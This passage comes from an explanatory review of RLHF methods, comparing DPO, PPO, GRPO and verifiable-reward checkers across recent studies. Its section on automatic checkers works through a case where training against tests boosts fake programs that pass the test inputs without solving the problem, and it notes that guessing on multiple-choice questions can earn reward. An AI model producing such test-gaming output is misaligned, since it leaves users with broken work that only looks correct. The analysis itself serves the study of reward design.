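Li's runs also include training with LoRA, which restricted the policy class but did almost no harm. LoRA trains small matrices added to a network and leaves the original weights fixed, so it can reach far fewer policies than full training. At 3 billion parameters, DPO scored 16.0% with LoRA and 14.4% with full training, a difference within the variation between random seeds. Supervised training on correct solutions also gave nearly equal scores. Restricting the policy class can do little harm if the smaller class still contains good policies for the task.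 Li had no reinforcement-learning run at this size, so the result doesn't show whether LoRA would widen the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning.

Even with a fixed reward model, the second stage of RLHF can produce a policy whose reward is far below the highest achievable. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with a new optimiser, DPPO, using the same 8-billion-parameter reward model. DPPO reached a higher learned reward on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, so GRPO had not found the best policy for its reward. If a study had compared only GRPO with DPO, GRPO's shortfall would have looked like a weakness of two-stage RLHF.

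The starting model can also reverse the ranking of the methods. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO with an objective called "direct reward" on HH-RLHF. The table gives win rates against the original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties.

| Model | Starting point | DPO | Direct reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | Instruction-tuned model | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen | After further supervised training | 82.0% | 73.8% |
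| Gemma | Instruction-tuned model | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma | After further supervised training | 54.2% | 75.9% |

For Qwen, supervised training made DPO better than direct reward, when it had been worse, without changing the architecture. For Gemma, direct reward remained much better than DPO. Neither result is strong evidence about the size of a model class, but both fit the earlier finding that DPO is sensitive to how well its data match the starting model.

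On small models and general tasks, the methods are often hard to tell apart. For example, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scored PPO at 4.94, DPO at 4.70 and GRPO at 4.69 on SmolLM 3B, averaged over eight kinds of task. On Llama 3.2 3B, DPO scored 6.45, GRPO 6.36 and PPO 6.23. The untrained SmolLM scored 4.84, above both DPO and GRPO, so these differences are probably too small to interpret.

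DPO still outperforms PPO in some recent work. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), DPO beat PPO in 62% of comparisons, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. The paper attributes this to PPO's reward model, which overrated responses unlike its training data. This is better evidence of a reward error than Rafailov and colleagues' result. But the explanation is about which responses the data covered, and a reward model of any size can be wrong about responses missing from its training data.

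None of these comparisons isolates either kind of mis-specification. A clean test would try every combination of a restricted or unrestricted policy with a restricted or unrestricted reward model. It would train everything on labels from one known reward and give each method the same fresh pairs and equal tuning. Shi and colleagues came closest to this, using a model with 774 million parameters.

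### What developers use now

Developers have increasingly combined the methods. The early commercial assistants ChatGPT and Claude used reward models and PPO, according to Xu and colleagues. DPO appeared in May 2023, but people didn't find settings that worked until the autumn, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made DPO popular for open models, and much of the research in 2024 was on variants of it.

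In 2025, attention returned to reinforcement learning, largely because of reasoning models. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with GRPO at scale on problems with checkable answers, as Lanchantin and colleagues describe. It also trained R1 on tasks without such answers. The Allen Institute for AI had already used both DPO and reinforcement learning for Tülu 3 in 2024, running DPO first and then reinforcement learning against automatic checkers.

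Lanchantin and colleagues tested how training on a chat reward model interacts with training on mathematics. Training only on the chat reward model lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the highest AlpacaEval score, 78.8, but left Math500 accuracy at 33.3%, so the later reward undid the gains from the earlier one. Training on chat first and mathematics second gave 71.9 on AlpacaEval and 54.7% on Math500. Mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch gave 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500.

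When a developer uses a checker in place of the learned reward model on some prompts, which network is mis-specified depends on the prompt. The reward model may be wrong about mathematics but adequate for chat, and the checker avoids the reward model's errors only on the prompts where it is used.

### What an automatic checker fixes

A checker gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes some test and 0 if it fails. If passing the test is all that people want, this is the true reward, and it can't be wrong because of a small reward class or too few comparisons. But people usually also want things the test doesn't measure, and the reward is mis-specified for those.

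All passing responses to a prompt have the same reward, so according to the closed form for the optimal policy, training an unrestricted policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference policy, however good or bad the responses are in ways the reward doesn't test.

Suppose a model writes a correct program 1% of the time and a failing one 98% of the time. The remaining 1% are fake programs that return the right outputs for the test inputs without solving the problem. At $\beta=0.1$, training against the tests raises the probability of passing to 99.8%, with correct and fake programs each making up 49.9% of the output. If fake programs received the same reward as failing ones, the policy would write a correct program 99.6% of the time.

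Checkers can also misjudge what they are supposed to test. Li found that the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.9% on GSM8K when the grader accepted answers in any format, but 10.7% when it required the expected format. Using the strict grader as a reward would mostly train such a model to format its answers. That may explain why GRPO's lead at 1.5 billion parameters did not carry over to MATH, a harder benchmark, where it came fourth of five methods and all five were within 0.54 points of one another.

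Lanchantin and colleagues designed their mathematics training around these limits. Their checker treats equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 1/2 as the same answer. They removed problems that ask for a proof, because comparing final answers can't verify one. They also removed multiple-choice questions, since a model can earn the reward by guessing.

Using a checker to label answers also changes what DPO fits. A correct answer always beats an incorrect one, so no finite reward gap matches the labels, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap. The regularised value, however, is highest when the gap is exactly 1. Online DPO still scored about as well as GRPO in mathematics, which suggests that training ended before this difference mattered or that accuracy alone isn't enough to detect it.

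A policy can be hard to learn even when the reward is exact. When the sampled answers to a problem are all wrong or all right, DPO has no pair of correct and incorrect answers to compare, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half the mathematics problems in each batch for this reason. In Xu and colleagues' programming runs, PPO with test cases raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 44.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score went from 30.0% to 29.4%. The smaller model may have been unable to represent a better policy, or it may have written too few correct programs for PPO to find one.
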